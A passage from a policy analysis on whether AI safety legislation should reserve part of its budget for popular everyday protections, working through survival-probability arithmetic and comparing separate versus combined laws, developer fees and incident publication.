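2. With 90 units at the frontier and 10 for visible protection, 866.0 remain, so the programme prevents 5,434.0.
3. Expected prevention is each figure multiplied by the programme's chance of survival. The second plan therefore does better if it raises that chance by more than 5,507.5/5,434.0 − 1, or about 1.4% in relative terms.

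If the frontier programme alone has a 70% chance of surviving, it prevents 3,855 units on average. With visible protection and a 71% chance of surviving, the average is 3,858. So the funder should reserve the 10 units if doing so raises the chance of survival by even one percentage point.

The visible programme could be worth funding even if it reduced no harm. If its 10 units produced only goodwill, survival would have to rise from 70% to just under 72% to justify them. This should worry anyone who dislikes token programmes, because it gives politicians a reason to fund something popular but useless.

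Suppose the broad duties annoy thousands of employers, and the chance of survival falls from 70% to 65%. Expected prevention drops to 3,532, a loss of 323 units. Moving the money accounts for 51 of those units, and the lower chance of survival accounts for the rest. If the chance of survival rises to 75% instead, the gain is 220 units. A funder who thinks either change is possible should therefore be about 60% sure that the visible protection will help before including it.

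The required improvement is larger if repeal would not undo all of the harm reduction, or if the funder reserves more of the budget. For example, if companies would keep enough safeguards after repeal to preserve half of the harm reduction, survival would have to rise from 70% to about 72.3%.

| Units reserved for visible protection | Harm prevented while the programme lasts | Chance of survival needed to match 70% with none reserved |
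|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,434 | 71% |
| 20 | 5,306 | 73% |
| 36 | 4,967 | 78% |
| 50 | 4,495 | 86% |

Nobody can estimate a law's chance of survival to within one percentage point, so in practice the choice depends on whether a particular protection would attract more supporters than opponents. The near-unanimous votes for Adam's Law suggest that some child protections could, while Colorado's retreat from its first AI act suggests that broad duties on employers might attract more opponents.

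### Ways to combine them

A legislature could reserve a minimum share of its safety budget for everyday protection. This gives advocates of both aims a reason to defend the total budget and stops officials from quietly moving everything to one side. The table suggests keeping the share small if frontier harm is very large, but a small share may not cover the cost of setting up a new service. Reserving a share also doesn't guarantee the size of the total budget, as Congress's anti-terrorism grants showed. If the minimum expired after a few years, legislators would at least have to reconsider it as the risks change.

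Publishing more about audits and incidents would take much less effort. If it took one unit of the 100 and prevented no harm directly, survival would have to rise only from 70% to about 70.2% to make up for it. The FRONTIER Act would already require developers to publish redacted audit reports, but critical incident reports would go to officials. A yearly public statement could describe the most serious incidents in plain language and explain what each company had fixed. People in Gilens and colleagues' experiment rewarded politicians for prevention when they heard about it. But readers who saw a list of 80 incidents could also conclude that the rules had failed, and companies might report less if they expected bad headlines.

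Fees on large developers could pay for services that people use. New York and Illinois already make these companies cover administrative costs. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed funding a new federal AI authority through charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A legislature could also use fees to fund help for victims of fraud or deepfakes. To use invented numbers, if eight developers each paid $20 million a year, the $160 million would be enough for a helpline to answer four million calls at $40 each.

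This would impose no new duties on ordinary employers, so it should create fewer opponents than a rule on every use of AI. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward help they receive personally also supports it. But the eight developers would have more reason to lobby, and the helpline would depend on the success of the companies that pay for it. Callers might defend the helpline without caring about audits, and a legislature could satisfy them by keeping the fee and repealing the rest.

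California has separate laws for the two aims, SB 53 and Adam's Law, so if a court or legislature removes one, the other stays in force. In the budget example, suppose a frontier law with 90 units of the budget has a 70% chance of survival, and a separate chatbot law with the other 10 has a 90% chance. Together they would prevent about 3,817 units of harm on average. A single combined law would prevent 4,075 if including the chatbot protection raised its chance of survival to 75%, but only 3,532 if it lowered that chance to 65%. Keeping the laws separate therefore gives up a possible gain of about 258 units to avoid a possible loss of about 285.

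Separate laws also suit both strategies. The broad coalition could campaign for both laws, while someone who agreed with Leicht could support only the frontier law. But legislators have limited time, and a parents' group that has already won its own law has less reason to help pass the frontier law.

Some measures serve both aims without any bargaining. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends looking for proposals that reduce AI risks and also genuinely help with something else, such as faster vaccine development or better preparation for attacks on infrastructure. If a hospital can keep treating patients during a cyberattack, those patients may notice that their operations went ahead. Whittlestone also warns against promoting safety policies under false pretences.
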